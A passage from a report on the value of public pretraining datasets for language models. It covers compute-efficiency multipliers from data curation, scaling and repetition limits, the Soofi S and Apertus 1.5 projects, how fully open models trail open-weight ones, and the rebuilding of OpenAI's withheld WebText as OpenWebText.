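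The Pile did much worse than OpenWebText, although it is newer and far larger. Patel and Han point out that EleutherAI built it for variety, while OLMES consists mostly of questions in web-style English. Many of the Pile's tokens probably do little to raise OLMES scores. Li and colleagues saw a similar effect when they added Wikipedia, books, scientific papers and code to an early DCLM-Baseline, which lowered its core score by 1.6 points, although the same additions raised C4's by 2.2. Someone who wanted a model for legal or medical text might rank these datasets differently. The Pile's multiplier is also uncertain because Patel and Han had to extrapolate to get it.

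The experiment was very small. Its largest budget, 10¹⁹ FLOP, was half that of DCLM's lowest tier, and takes about 13 hours to use on one H100. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough to train a model of roughly 290 million parameters on 6 billion tokens. OpenWebText, the smallest dataset, has about 9 billion tokens, so none of the datasets had to be repeated. The result of 12.0 therefore measures the quality of each token and doesn't reflect the larger size of the newer datasets. Size would matter a great deal in a 10-trillion-token run, because a developer with only OpenWebText would have to repeat it more than a thousand times.

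Patel and Han add that they could tune only a few settings, so the figures for recipes are less certain than their error bars suggest. They also tested only one recipe and one dataset per year, and a different choice could have changed the result.

### Where this conflicts with estimates of algorithmic progress

Forecasters have usually divided AI progress into more computing and "algorithmic progress", which includes better data. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) gives the most widely used estimate of the second. It fits a statistical relationship across about 230 language models between each model's loss (its error in predicting text), its parameters, its training tokens and its date. It estimates that the computing needed to reach a given loss falls about threefold a year. This method counts cleaner text, and anything else that makes a later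 model better with the same number of parameters and training tokens, as algorithmic progress.

A threefold improvement each year compounds to more than 700-fold over six years, but Patel and Han found a 15-fold improvement. Part of the difference comes from the choice of period. Ho and colleagues studied models going back to 2012, when language models used older designs such as the LSTM, which reads text one step at a time. Patel and Han started with GPT-2, which already used the transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM and that nearly all language models now use. They also measured exam scores instead of loss and held the tokenizer fixed.

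The threefold figure is uncertain. A review in the newsletter of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, gives it a 95% interval of 1.5 to 64 times a year. The reviewer, who co-wrote the paper, concedes that the method treats all developers at a given date as equally good. Another researcher, Parker Whitfill, has argued that correcting this could make the estimated growth rate as much as nine times slower.

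#### Gains that depend on scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify which inventions produced the total gain, which Ho and colleagues estimated at about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. They removed improvements from a small transformer one at a time and measured what each had contributed. Most contributed less than a factor of 2. Here too, the combined gain was well below the product of the separate gains, since all the changes since the LSTM together gave a 7.9-fold gain and the product was 21.7.

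Gundlach and colleagues then trained LSTMs and transformers at several sizes and found that the gap widened with scale. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the transformer to reach a fairly poor loss, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. Extrapolating to the budgets of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain in computing efficiency to the transformer, a 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between parameters and tokens, and a 2.6-fold gain to everything else they tested. Multiplied together, these make a gain of about 3,360 times, or 2.1 times a year. Their models had at most 29 million parameters, so this is a very long extrapolation, and the total is sensitive to the fitted slopes. In their abstract for the 2026 ICML conference, the total was 6,930.

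If this account is right, much of the measured progress since 2017 came from using more compute with an existing design. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) illustrates this with a hypothetical world that adopts the transformer in 2018 and invents nothing afterwards. As developers in that world build larger models, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM keeps growing, and the usual method counts this growth as continuing algorithmic progress.

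Gundlach and colleagues estimate from published comparisons, mainly DCLM's, that better data gives a gain of at most 3x. They ran no dataset experiments themselves, call the estimate highly uncertain, and leave it out of their total. That total, 3,360x, falls short of 22,000x by a factor of 6.5, and they list data selection as one possible source of the difference.

The gain of at most 3 and the gain of 12 mostly describe different datasets. The account by Gundlach and colleagues stops in 2023. In the DCLM contest, the older web datasets scored close together, and the large jump came with the fastText classifier in 2024. Patel and Han's final dataset, from 2025, uses a classifier that its makers trained to predict which text improves a model. Gundlach and colleagues cite Patel and Han and accept that newer datasets like this one could have a larger effect. Data curation plausibly gave modest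 gains until about 2023 and much larger ones afterwards, at least on multiple-choice exams.

#### The argument that most progress is data progress

The view that data explains most of what people call algorithmic progress predates Patel and Han's experiment. Epoch AI's review credits Millidge, an AI researcher, with the best argument for it. He observes that model architecture has changed little, while developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily processed and often synthetic text, aimed at the tasks they want models to do. His example is Qwen 3, a 2025 Alibaba model that performs far better than Llama 2 with nearly the same architecture. He also points to the data-labelling companies Surge AI and Scale AI, which each take in about a billion dollars a year.

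Millidge says he is arguing from experience and has no detailed evidence. He suggested training old and new recipes on old and new data, and expected the data to matter more. Patel and Han's grid is close to that test, and its results matched his prediction at small scale. But it tests only part of his claim, because much of the data he has in mind consists of answers that companies pay experts to write, or practice environments for later stages of training. Developers rarely publish these, so a large share of the data progress he describes doesn't reach people who download public datasets.

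Epoch AI's reviewer thinks that better data and scale-dependent gains both matter but isn't sure that either fully explains the totals people have measured. The reviewer's own estimate, which includes later training stages, is a gain of about 10 times per year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50. The reviewer also notes that when a large model writes or rates text for a smaller one, the multiplier usually leaves out the computing that went into the large model. FineWeb-Edu's multiplier of 9, for instance, doesn't include the computing Meta used to train Llama 3, whose ratings were used to train the dataset's classifier. Anyone who downloads FineWeb-Edu benefits from that computing without having to repeat it.

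Nanochat, a small open project, trains a model that matches GPT-2 on DCLM's core tasks for $73, while GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* splits this 600-fold saving into factors of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning methods, 2.5 from more efficient software and 8 from better data (nanochat trains on FineWeb-Edu). The data factor is close to Patel and Han's 12, but it is weak support for their estimate because it is a guess, and the four factors were chosen to multiply to 600.

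### Whether the gain holds for larger models

Patel and Han doubt that their result would hold for large models. They hypothesize, but didn't test, that a small model has limited capacity, so every token of advertising or gibberish takes the place of something useful. A large model has spare capacity and may learn nearly as well from a messy dataset as from a clean one. If so, the curves would converge and the multiplier would shrink.

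Li and colleagues found a more encouraging pattern when they compared ten curation methods at different model sizes. Methods that worked well in small models generally also worked well in models trained with almost 300 times as much compute. Scores at 7 billion parameters had a correlation of 0.885 with scores at 412 million and 0.919 with scores at 1.4 billion. These high correlations show that the order is roughly preserved, but the gap between good and bad datasets could still narrow in larger models.

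Ardalani, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs*, looked at the curves directly. They made 23 versions of a Common Crawl dataset by filtering, deduplicating or rewriting it, and trained over 2,000 models with between 100 million and 8 billion parameters. For each version they fitted the standard equation

L = A/D^α + B/N^β + E

where L is the loss, D the number of tokens, N the number of parameters and E the error that remains however large the model gets. A and B set how much the model loses from having limited data and limited size, and α and β set how quickly those losses shrink as D and N grow. If better data lowered only A and B, the curves would stay roughly parallel and a multiplier measured on small models would hold for large ones.

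Ardalani and colleagues found that changing the data also changed the exponents α and β, often in conflicting ways. Datasets with better exponents tended to have worse values of A and B, so they gave worse results at small scale and caught up at larger scale. Many of the curves crossed, so a dataset that was best for small models could be worse than another for larger ones. The best choice also depended on whether the developer was short of computing power or text. Ardalani and colleagues advise against choosing a dataset based on small experiments alone.

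Many of these crossings lie well outside the range they tested. Their largest models had 8 billion parameters and their longest runs used 200 billion tokens, so no run took more than about 10²² FLOP. They extend the curves to Llama 3.1 405B, Meta's largest model of 2024, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, or roughly 4,000 times as much.

They also measured loss. By their fitted curves, removing exact duplicates shrinks the dataset to 83% of its size and cuts the computing needed by a factor of 100. In *Datasets, Documents, and Repetitions*, Fang, Pouransari and colleagues (2025) found that more thorough deduplication could do harm. When they trained 7-billion-parameter models on 138 billion tokens from DCLM-Baseline, removing near-duplicates across the whole dataset before drawing the sample lowered the MMLU score from 42.2% to 28.5%. As with FineWeb, deduplication had reduced the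 share of better pages, which tend to have more copies. Deduplication can therefore have a huge multiplier when measured by loss but one below 1 when measured by exam scores.

### Running short of filtered text

Strict filtering also leaves too little text for large training runs. The table shows how many times a developer would have to go through each dataset to fill each of three runs. The 10-trillion-token run is for the hypothetical 500-billion-parameter model from earlier in the report.

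| Dataset | Tokens | DCLM 7B run, 2.6 trillion | 500B run, 10 trillion | Llama 3.1 405B, 15.6 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DCLM-Baseline without near-duplicates | about 1 trillion | 2.6 | 10 | 16 |
| FineWeb-Edu | 1.3 trillion | 2 | 7.7 | 12 |
| DCLM-Baseline | 3.8 trillion | 0.7 | 2.6 | 4.1 |
| FineWeb | 15 trillion | 0.2 | 0.7 | 1 |

Muennighoff and colleagues found that developers can repeat text about four times before it becomes clearly worse than fresh text. Fang and colleagues later asked whether it is better to repeat a small, clean dataset or to train once on a larger, dirtier one. They compared DCLM-Baseline with its parent, a RefinedWeb-style dataset ten times its size.

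In the largest test, the models had 12.6 billion parameters and trained on 252 billion tokens, using 1.9 × 10²² FLOP of compute. Models trained on a single pass through DCLM-Baseline scored 0.550 on the core tasks, while those trained on ten passes through a tenth as much text scored 0.489. Doubling the weight decay, a setting that keeps parameters small and discourages memorisation, raised the ten-pass score to 0.523. With that adjustment, ten passes through the filtered text beat one pass through the parent dataset.

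This is good evidence that filtering remains worthwhile when text is somewhat scarce. The 500-billion-parameter run would make about eight passes through FineWeb-Edu, with fewer than three unique tokens per parameter. The test by Fang and colleagues made ten passes with two unique tokens per parameter, so the proportions are similar. However, the run would use about 1,600 times as much compute as the test, and nobody has shown that the result holds at that scale.

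Fang and colleagues found that good datasets lose value through repetition about as quickly as poor ones. They expect that when text is much scarcer than computing, repeating the loosely filtered dataset a couple of times would work better than repeating the strictly filtered one many times. Leading developers may be in that position. Patel and Han say that some frontier models are trained on up to 100 times as many tokens per parameter as is best for a fixed compute budget. A developer doing that would need dozens of passes through a strictly filtered dataset.

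A compromise is to repeat only the best pages. When Fang and colleagues had about twice as much text as they needed, the best method was to include more copies of higher-ranked pages. This gets more out of a fixed collection but doesn't add new text.

Most public datasets are also selected from the same archive, Common Crawl. Between 2019 and 2025, curators went from using a small part of the web to choosing carefully from nearly all of that archive, and they can make that change only once. Patel and Han point out that there is a limit to how well a fixed stock of pages can be sorted, so further gains may depend on synthetic text. They write that pretraining progress will lose its main driver if synthetic text adds little, though they have no particular reason to expect that it will add little. Ardalani and colleagues found, as Niklaus and colleagues did, that rewritten text works best when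 mixed with original text. They add that the best proportions change with scale. Neither they nor Patel and Han tested whether synthetic text can replace new web pages in a training run of many trillions of tokens.

### What the measurements support at each size

The evidence is good for small training runs, up to about 10²⁰ FLOP. This is the scale of a student project or a company's test model, and it takes at most a few days on one H100. At this scale, a model trained on a 2025 dataset can match the exam scores of one trained on 2019 data with about a twelfth of the computing. That is an efficiency gain of 1.51 times a year, so someone who already has last year's best dataset should expect the next one to reduce the computing needed by about a third.

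The gain for medium runs, from about 10²¹ to 10²⁴ FLOP, is also well supported but harder to quantify. University consortia and smaller companies train at this scale. FineWeb-Edu's multiplier of 9 on MMLU and the DCLM model's multiplier of roughly 7 against Llama 2 both come from this range, as does the finding that filtered text can usefully be repeated ten times. The gains are smaller on broader sets of tests. A multiplier of 3 to 7 over the public datasets of 2023 seems reasonable for general-knowledge tests, with less for code, mathematics and specialist subjects. Developers at this scale also need large datasets. A 2.6-trillion-token run on the Pile, which has about 300 billion tokens, would need about nine passes through the data.

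No public experiment has measured the multiplier for frontier-sized runs, above about 10²⁵ FLOP. Llama 3.1 405B used nearly four million times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest run. The baseline is also different, because a frontier developer compares a public dataset with its own private one. Li and colleagues report MMLU scores of 71.9% for Alibaba's Qwen 2 7B and 69.9% for Microsoft's Phi-3, both trained on private data, and 63.7% for the DCLM model. The three models differed in more than their data, so these scores don't show how much of the lead came from better text. If a developer's own data is already as good as the best public set, the multiplier from downloading that set is close to 1, and the developer gains mainly extra text to mix in. A developer that can afford a frontier-sized run but has no curation team would gain much more.

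## Who trains on published datasets and what they still lack

A published dataset should help most when a developer has chips but no team to curate data. Most of the documented recent users fit that description, but several early users don't. Microsoft, NVIDIA, Meta and Anthropic all used text from the Pile, even though they had the expertise to collect their own.

### Who used the Pile

Microsoft and NVIDIA used the Pile on the largest scale. In October 2021 they announced Megatron-Turing NLG, a joint model with 530 billion parameters, then the largest of its kind. Their paper lists 15 training datasets, 11 of them from the Pile. The team kept the parts it thought best and added newer web text it had filtered itself.

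Meta relied less on published datasets for Llama 1. Its 2023 paper on the model lists Books3, the Pile's collection of copied books, as one of two book sources that together made up 4.5% of the training mixture. Another 15% came from Google's C4, and two-thirds came from Common Crawl text that Meta had processed itself.

Journalists and a court made Anthropic's use public. In 2024 the investigative outlet Proof News reported that the Pile contained subtitles from many YouTube videos, and an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the company had used the Pile for Claude. According to a federal judge's June 2025 order in a suit brought by authors, an Anthropic co-founder also downloaded Books3 in early 2021, around the time the Pile came out.

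Other large companies used the Pile for less prominent models. Bloomberg took about half the text for its 2023 finance model from public datasets, the largest of which was the Pile. Apple trained its small OpenELM models of 2024 entirely on public data, including the Pile and parts of RedPajama and Dolma, and told reporters that these models didn't power its products.

So published datasets did supply firms that were already ahead, at least between 2021 and 2023. They probably helped mainly by saving these firms time, since a company could have gathered much of the Pile's text on its own. The record is also lopsided, because it covers only firms that described their data, answered a reporter or ended up in court. OpenAI finished GPT-3 before the Pile existed and has said little about its training text since, so its absence from this list is weak evidence either way.

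### Start-ups, universities and public projects

Smaller developers often train mostly on published text. Cerebras, a chip start-up, trained seven models on the Pile in 2023, the largest with 13 billion parameters. That year MosaicML trained MPT-7B on a trillion tokens, largely from C4, RedPajama and a public collection of code, and offered the model for commercial use. Databricks agreed to buy MosaicML for $1.3 billion that summer.

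University groups now train on far more text. *daVinci-LLM* (Qin, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model that researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partner institutes trained on 8 trillion tokens. About 4.1 trillion of those tokens came from the first version of Nemotron-CC, and others came from NVIDIA's code and mathematics datasets. The team could therefore spend its effort on rewriting scientific books and papers and on running more than 200 ablations. They report an overall score comparable to that of OLMo 3 7B, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI with more than twice as many parameters.

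Two public projects from 2026 document their data source by source. *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (Droste, Fitzek and colleagues, 2026) describes Germany's Soofi S, and *From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) describes Switzerland's Apertus 1.5. The table lists them alongside the other cases.

| Model | Year | Developer | Published data it used | Extent |
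|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megatron-Turing NLG | 2021 | Microsoft and NVIDIA | The Pile | 11 of 15 datasets |
| Llama 1 | 2023 | Meta | Books3, C4 | under a fifth of the mixture |
| Cerebras-GPT | 2023 | Cerebras | The Pile | all of it |
| BloombergGPT | 2023 | Bloomberg | The Pile, C4, Wikipedia | about half |
| OpenELM | 2024 | Apple | The Pile, RefinedWeb, RedPajama, Dolma | all of it |
| daVinci-LLM | 2026 | Shanghai Jiao Tong University and partners | Nemotron-CC and other NVIDIA sets, MegaMath | Nemotron-CC alone, about half |
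| Soofi S | 2026 | German public consortium | NVIDIA's Nemotron sets, Dolma 3, Hugging Face sets | about 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 | 2026 | Swiss universities and supercomputing centre | DCLM-Edu, FineWeb2-HQ+, many others | all of it |

NVIDIA's data appears in all three 2026 rows. SKT in South Korea and the OpenEuroLLM consortium also train on it. A single chip company has become a main supplier of text to public AI projects on two continents.

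#### What download counts miss

The download counts that Hugging Face shows beside each dataset are a poor measure of use. A company that downloads FineWeb once and copies it to all its clusters is counted once, while a student whose script keeps failing may be counted many times. The counts also leave out downloads from other sites, and in the Pile's first years people mostly downloaded it from an outside archive.

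Download counts also miss uses of a dataset through its derivatives. The largest text source in Apertus 1.5 is DCLM-Edu, which Hugging Face made by running its educational classifier over DCLM-Baseline. The DataComp-LM team had already done most of the curation in building DCLM-Baseline, but the Swiss team's download of DCLM-Edu didn't add to DCLM-Baseline's count.

Earlier research cited in *A Cartography of Open Collaboration in Open Source AI* (Linåker, Osborne and colleagues, 2025) found that 1% of the models on Hugging Face drew 99% of the downloads. Datasets may well follow a similar pattern, though that research didn't cover them. Linåker and colleagues interviewed developers from 14 open-model projects, and their definition of collaboration includes one group building on another's files without any contact. When datasets are reused this way, a publisher may never learn who trained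 on its text. Projects' own reports are better evidence of this than download counts, but they miss projects that don't publish any.

### Soofi S

Soofi S is a German and English model built by a consortium of research institutes and firms with funding from the German economics ministry. It is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 3.2 billion of its 31.6 billion parameters for each token. It was trained on 26.7 trillion tokens, which gives a training compute of about 5 × 10²³ FLOP under the formula C = 6ND, with the active parameters as N.

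The consortium trained it in Munich between March and May 2026 on up to 512 of NVIDIA's B200 chips, using roughly 253,000 chip-hours. If a B200 rents for $4 an hour, that much computing costs about $1 million. The figure excludes staff, failed experiments and the work of making the data.

NVIDIA did most of that work. For the first and longest phase, Droste and colleagues assembled a pool of 23 trillion tokens, counting repeats. NVIDIA's web text accounts for 11.6 trillion, and its code, mathematics, science and instruction sets bring its total to about 19 trillion, or four-fifths of the pool. NVIDIA had already sorted the web pages into quality tiers, so the team could choose its web text largely by setting how many times to repeat each file, using the best tiers several times and leaving out the middle one.

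Good German text was harder to find, and the team wanted much more German than NVIDIA's recipe included. They raised its share to 7% in the first phase and 15% in the second. To get enough, they went through the top tenth of HPLT, a European web collection, more than eight times, about twice as many passes as earlier research had found nearly harmless. They also used English web pages machine-translated into German. Droste and colleagues name the supply of high-quality German text as the main obstacle to further improvement.

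One source isn't public. Genios, a commercial archive, licensed 193 million articles from 916 German newspapers and trade journals to the consortium. These articles made up 1.3% of the first phase. The team can publish statistics about them but not the articles themselves, so an outsider could rebuild only about 99% of the mixture.

In its team's own tests, Soofi S beat every other fully open model included. It averaged 77.3 on the English tests, against 75.8 for OLMo 3 32B and 71.1 for the 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0. Its lead was larger in German, where it scored 85.3 against 79.4 for Apertus.

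The English lead may be slightly inflated, because the second phase included a small dataset of reworded training questions from 25 standard benchmarks. This practice is fairly common, but it can raise scores on those benchmarks without a matching gain elsewhere. The dataset also contained reworded questions from the test set of GPQA, a collection of graduate-level science questions. GPQA comes as a single file labelled "train", so the team's script treated the questions as training data. Outsiders found the mistake by reading the published dataset, and Droste and colleagues withdrew the GPQA scores and recalculated the averages.

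The programming results show a similar pattern. Soofi S leads OLMo 3 32B by nearly 11 points on HumanEval, an old and widely copied set of short coding tasks, but trails it by one point on LBPP, a benchmark whose makers took care to keep it out of training data.

### Apertus 1.5

Apertus has stricter rules for training data than Soofi S. It uses only datasets that anyone can download, so it has no equivalent of Genios. It excludes pages whose owners disallow crawling, even if the pages were crawled before the owner objected. It also excludes sources that forbid commercial use.

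Apertus 1.5 continues the training of two earlier models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, each already trained on 15 trillion tokens. The smaller model was trained on another 4 trillion tokens, about 2.4 trillion of them plain text, and the larger one on another 2 trillion. Many of the added tokens came from images and audio, which the earlier models couldn't take as input.

Xu and colleagues tested each candidate text source before using it. They trained a small model on FineWeb, finished it on FineWeb-Edu, and then repeated the FineWeb-Edu stage with the new source replacing 30% of the text. A general source had to improve the scores, and a specialist one, such as legal text, had to help in its own field without noticeable harm elsewhere. For most of the main training run, DCLM-Edu made up nearly half of the text and multilingual web pages another fifth. In the final stretch, the team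 raised the share of mathematics and code from 15% to 41% and added about 3 billion tokens of instructions with answers, which had improved scores in both subjects in their experiments.

The smaller model improved substantially in those subjects, with its average on reasoning, mathematics and code rising from 34.0 to 53.1 before the main instruction training. Its average on factual knowledge barely changed, from 43.8 to 43.5, because a large drop on one reading test offset gains on the exams.

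Even with the data in hand, the team had to abandon its first attempt at the smaller model. The files were scattered across team members' personal directories, with no single list, and the launch scripts missed the best English web text, the mathematics and the code without warning. The model's error in predicting text eventually recovered, but its test scores didn't. The team had also set the learning rate too high, so the missing text may not explain all of the damage. Later, an automatic clean-up on the supercomputer deleted part of the prepared text, and the team had to regenerate it.

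### How far fully open models trail

Xu and colleagues also ran other developers' models through the same tests, which gives a better comparison than collecting scores from separate reports. The table shows the best fully open model and the best open-weight model on each test, among the larger models. "Base" models have only been through pretraining, while "finished" models have also been trained to follow instructions and were tested here without a long reasoning step.

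| Test | Stage | Best fully open | Best open-weight | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (everyday situations) | base | Marin 32B, 85.0 | Qwen3.5 27B, 83.4 | −1.6 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | base | OLMo 3 32B, 92.3 | Qwen3.5 27B, 98.7 | 6.4 |
| Minerva MATH (competition problems) | base | OLMo 3 32B, 46.1 | Qwen3.5 27B, 72.0 | 25.9 |
| MMLU-Pro (a harder MMLU) | base | OLMo 3 32B, 48.0 | Qwen3.5 27B, 78.0 | 30.0 |
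| IFEval (obeying instructions) | finished | Apertus 1.5 70B, 87.8 | Gemma 4 31B, 90.9 | 3.1 |
| MATH-500 (competition problems) | finished | K2-V2 70B, 85.8 | Gemma 4 31B, 96.4 | 10.6 |
| MMLU-Pro | finished | K2-V2 70B, 73.3 | Gemma 4 31B, 84.8 | 11.5 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | finished | K2-V2 70B, 54.2 | Gemma 4 31B, 72.1 | 17.9 |

Fully open models nearly match open-weight models on ordinary language understanding. They trail on hard exams and mathematics, where the open-weight models do better with fewer parameters. Gemma 4 has less than half as many as K2-V2. The fully open scores also overstate what any one of these models can do, because no single model achieves all of them. K2-V2, the best fully open model on the exams, scores only 31.1 on IFEval.

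Fully open models compare better on multilingual tests. Both large Apertus models come within about a point of Qwen3.5 27B on the multilingual average for base models. K2 Horizon, the largest fully open release of 2026, was not tested, so the gap may already be smaller.

Droste and colleagues found smaller differences with a different set of tests. Qwen3.5 35B-A3B beat Soofi S by 4 points in English and 2.3 in German, and by 9 on MMLU-Pro. Both models use about 3 billion parameters per token. Much of the difference between the two sets of results comes from how each team asked the questions. The base version of OLMo 3 32B scored 63.0 on HumanEval in the German tests and 92.3 in the Swiss ones. Soofi S's score on a set of mathematics problems rose from 9.8 to 79.4 once the team stopped cutting its answers short.

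That makes it very hard to compare fully open models with closed ones, because neither team tested any closed models. The least bad option is a test with short, unambiguous answers, such as AIME, an American school mathematics competition where every answer is a whole number. With reasoning switched on, OLMo 3.1 32B scored 78.8% on the 2025 problems in the Swiss tests, and K2 Think V2 scored 74.6%. OpenAI reported 94.6% for GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI ran its own test, so a different method could explain a few points of the gap, and it has released much stronger models since. The best fully open models are clearly behind closed ones in mathematics, but AIME is probably too easy for current closed models, so it can't show how large the gap is.

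### The data that companies keep

Public corpora consist mainly of web pages, code, papers and text that models have rewritten. Companies have other material as well.

Some of it is text they have paid for. The Genios licence is a small example, and the larger developers have signed agreements with news publishers. According to the same court order that describes Anthropic's download of Books3, the company later bought millions of printed books and scanned them. A public project could afford some of these licences, as the Germans did, but it couldn't share the text, so each new project would have to pay again.

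Companies with popular products also have records of what people ask for and how they react to the answers. OpenAI, for example, uses consumers' ChatGPT conversations to improve its models unless the user opts out. Fully open projects have few users, so they have few such records. Linåker and colleagues mention a proposal for a shared public collection of user feedback, which would need many volunteers who agree to have their feedback published.

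NVIDIA and Hugging Face have released trillions of tokens of synthetic text, but other developers describe theirs without releasing it. Alibaba said it used earlier Qwen models to write trillions of tokens of textbooks, questions and code for Qwen 3. Nobody outside Alibaba can test how much that text contributed or check whether it contains benchmark questions, as the Soofi S data did. Such leaks could account for some of Qwen's lead in the table.

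Companies also keep private most of the answers they pay experts to write, and many of the tasks they use for reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model tries problems and a program rewards successful attempts. The public supply of these tasks is growing, however. Apertus 1.5 used about 349,000 problems, more than half of them in mathematics and instruction following, and many came from collections anyone can download.

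Tasks in which a model operates tools are scarcer and harder to work with. Xu and colleagues had some but left them out of the final run because the servers hosting the tools couldn't keep up. A set of mathematics problems is just a file, but a practice environment for an agent (a model that carries out a task over many steps) is software that must run in thousands of copies at once, so publishing it gives recipients less of what they need.

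#### Borrowing from open-weight models

Fully open projects use the output of open-weight models as a partial substitute for expert answers and user feedback. For one part of its instruction training, the Apertus team took answers from several large models, including Alibaba's Qwen3, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and MiniMax-M2.7. For another part, it generated answers with 24 models and used Qwen3 to grade them, so that Apertus could learn to prefer the better ones.

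After the main instruction training, further stages that included the graded answers raised the larger model's average score on the team's main tests from 52.2 to 61.2. Anyone can download the resulting datasets, so using them is consistent with Apertus's commitment to train only on public data. But the models that wrote and graded much of that text were trained on undisclosed data. The public therefore gets some of the benefit of private data through published weights.

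### Missing data or missing chips

Qin and colleagues argue that the organisations able to pay for large training runs have commercial reasons not to publish their work, while universities are free to publish but can't afford the runs. If a lack of computing power were all that held fully open models back, they should match other models trained with the same amount. A few pairs of models used similar enough amounts to test this.

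Soofi S has exactly the same design as NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Nano, which NVIDIA trained on a similar amount of text, about 25 trillion tokens. Soofi S scored 0.6 points higher in English and 4.6 points higher in German, but 7 points lower on LBPP and slightly lower in German competition mathematics. With equal computing, an outside team using mostly published text roughly matched the company that had supplied the text. NVIDIA has released much of Nemotron's training data, so the comparison doesn't show how an outside team would fare against developers that publish less.

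The smaller Apertus model is closely comparable to Llama 3.1 8B, since both have 8 billion parameters and were trained on about 15 trillion tokens, using about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP each. Meta didn't release Llama's training text. As a base model, Apertus 1.0 was slightly ahead on factual knowledge and multilingual tests, and slightly behind on general language understanding. On reasoning, mathematics and code, it scored 34.0 against Llama's 45.5. Because compute was about equal, the choice of training text probably explains most of that difference. Apertus 1.0 was trained on text in more than a thousand languages.

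The team then added 27% more tokens, including newer public datasets, more mathematics and code, and a little instruction data. The resulting model, Apertus 1.5, scored 53.1. Public data from 2025 and 2026 was enough for Apertus to overtake a strong open-weight model from 2024 with modestly more compute.

Qwen3.5 9B still scored nearly 19 points higher than the Swiss team's model, with 71.9 on the same tests. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, the figure it gave for Qwen 3, it used about twice as much computing as the Swiss team. In the DataComp-LM experiments, doubling the tokens for a 7-billion-parameter model raised its score by about five points on a different set of tests, and the gain should be smaller for models that have already seen trillions of tokens. The extra computing is therefore unlikely to explain the gap. Better data is the most likely explanation, though model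 design and leaked test questions may also have contributed.

More compute doesn't reliably make up for weaker data either. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus 1.0 used about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, some 12 times as much as Soofi S, but scored 6 points lower in English. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of data, because mixture-of-experts models such as Soofi S usually get more out of each FLOP, and Xu and colleagues now think they set the larger model's learning rate too low.

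Computing time, and the choice of how to use it, seem more likely than missing data to have limited Apertus 1.5's long reasoning. On the 2025 AIME problems, the larger Apertus 1.5 model scored 21.7% with reasoning on, while OLMo 3.1 32B scored 78.8%. Both are fully open, so the Swiss team could have used OLMo's data. The team's reinforcement learning was short, at 180 steps for the larger model, and the smaller model's scores were still rising when its run ended.

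Computing power is clearly the limit for the largest models. The Swiss team trained its 70-billion-parameter model on half the additional tokens it had planned because it needed the chips for its next project. Training both versions of that model took a total of about 7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, less than a fifth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A project with that much computing power can't find out whether public data would be good enough for a frontier model.

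### How much of the data advantage has gone

By about 2024, published datasets had removed much of the leading developers' advantage in one area, the general English web text used for pretraining. The Pile was useful to companies in 2021, but it fell well short of what OpenAI or DeepMind could assemble. Now that FineWeb, DCLM-Baseline and Nemotron-CC are available, a team with little curation experience can train a model of up to about 30 billion parameters that handles ordinary language about as well as open-weight models do. The evidence covers training runs of up to roughly 10²⁴ FLOP.

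Public datasets for mathematics and code caught up later and less completely. The results for Apertus and Soofi S suggest that by 2026 models trained on public data could beat the open-weight models of 2024 in these areas but were still well behind the best current ones. There is less public data in German, and Soofi S did well partly because its training data included repeated and translated text. The shortage is presumably worse for languages with fewer speakers online.

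The advantage is largest after pretraining. Licensed text can't be passed on, user records raise privacy problems, and practice environments are expensive to run. Fully open developers narrow the gap by learning from open-weight models, so their progress at this stage depends on whether companies such as Alibaba and Moonshot AI keep releasing weights. A rule against publishing pretraining text wouldn't stop them from learning from those models.

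## What happens when a dataset is withheld or withdrawn

The best evidence on what a publication ban could achieve comes from cases where developers kept a dataset private or publishers took one down. Outsiders built substitutes for three well-known private datasets, each within about seven months, and people kept using several other datasets long after their publishers had withdrawn them. But no state was trying to stop outsiders from building substitutes, so these cases mostly show how withholding a dataset works when others are free to replace it.

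### WebText and its copies

When OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019, it withheld the largest model, the training code and the training set, WebText. It feared people would use such models to produce fake news, spam and abuse. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the work, but said its policy would limit who did so first and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

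OpenAI also explained in the announcement that it had chosen pages by following links from Reddit. In *OpenGPT-2*, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues describe how two master's students at Brown University, with no experience of language modelling, used that description to build OpenWebText. They took links from a public archive of Reddit posts, extracted the text of the linked pages, kept the English ones, and removed near-duplicates and very short documents. OpenAI hadn't disclosed its cleaning rules, so the students wrote their own. According to OpenWebText2's *WebText Background*, the result was 40 GB and 8,013,769 documents, compared with the 40 GB and 8 million pages OpenAI gave for WebText.

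The students published OpenWebText before OpenAI released a sample of WebText in May 2019, so the copy took less than three months. In August the group released a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on it, using about $50,000 worth of computing, by their estimate, donated by Google. In the group's own tests, the model predicted text about as well as GPT-2 on most of the datasets they tried. Facebook used OpenWebText for its RoBERTa model, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023). A later rebuild, OpenWebText2, has 17.1 million documents and runs to April 2020, while WebText stopped at the end of 2017. EleutherAI included it in the Pile.

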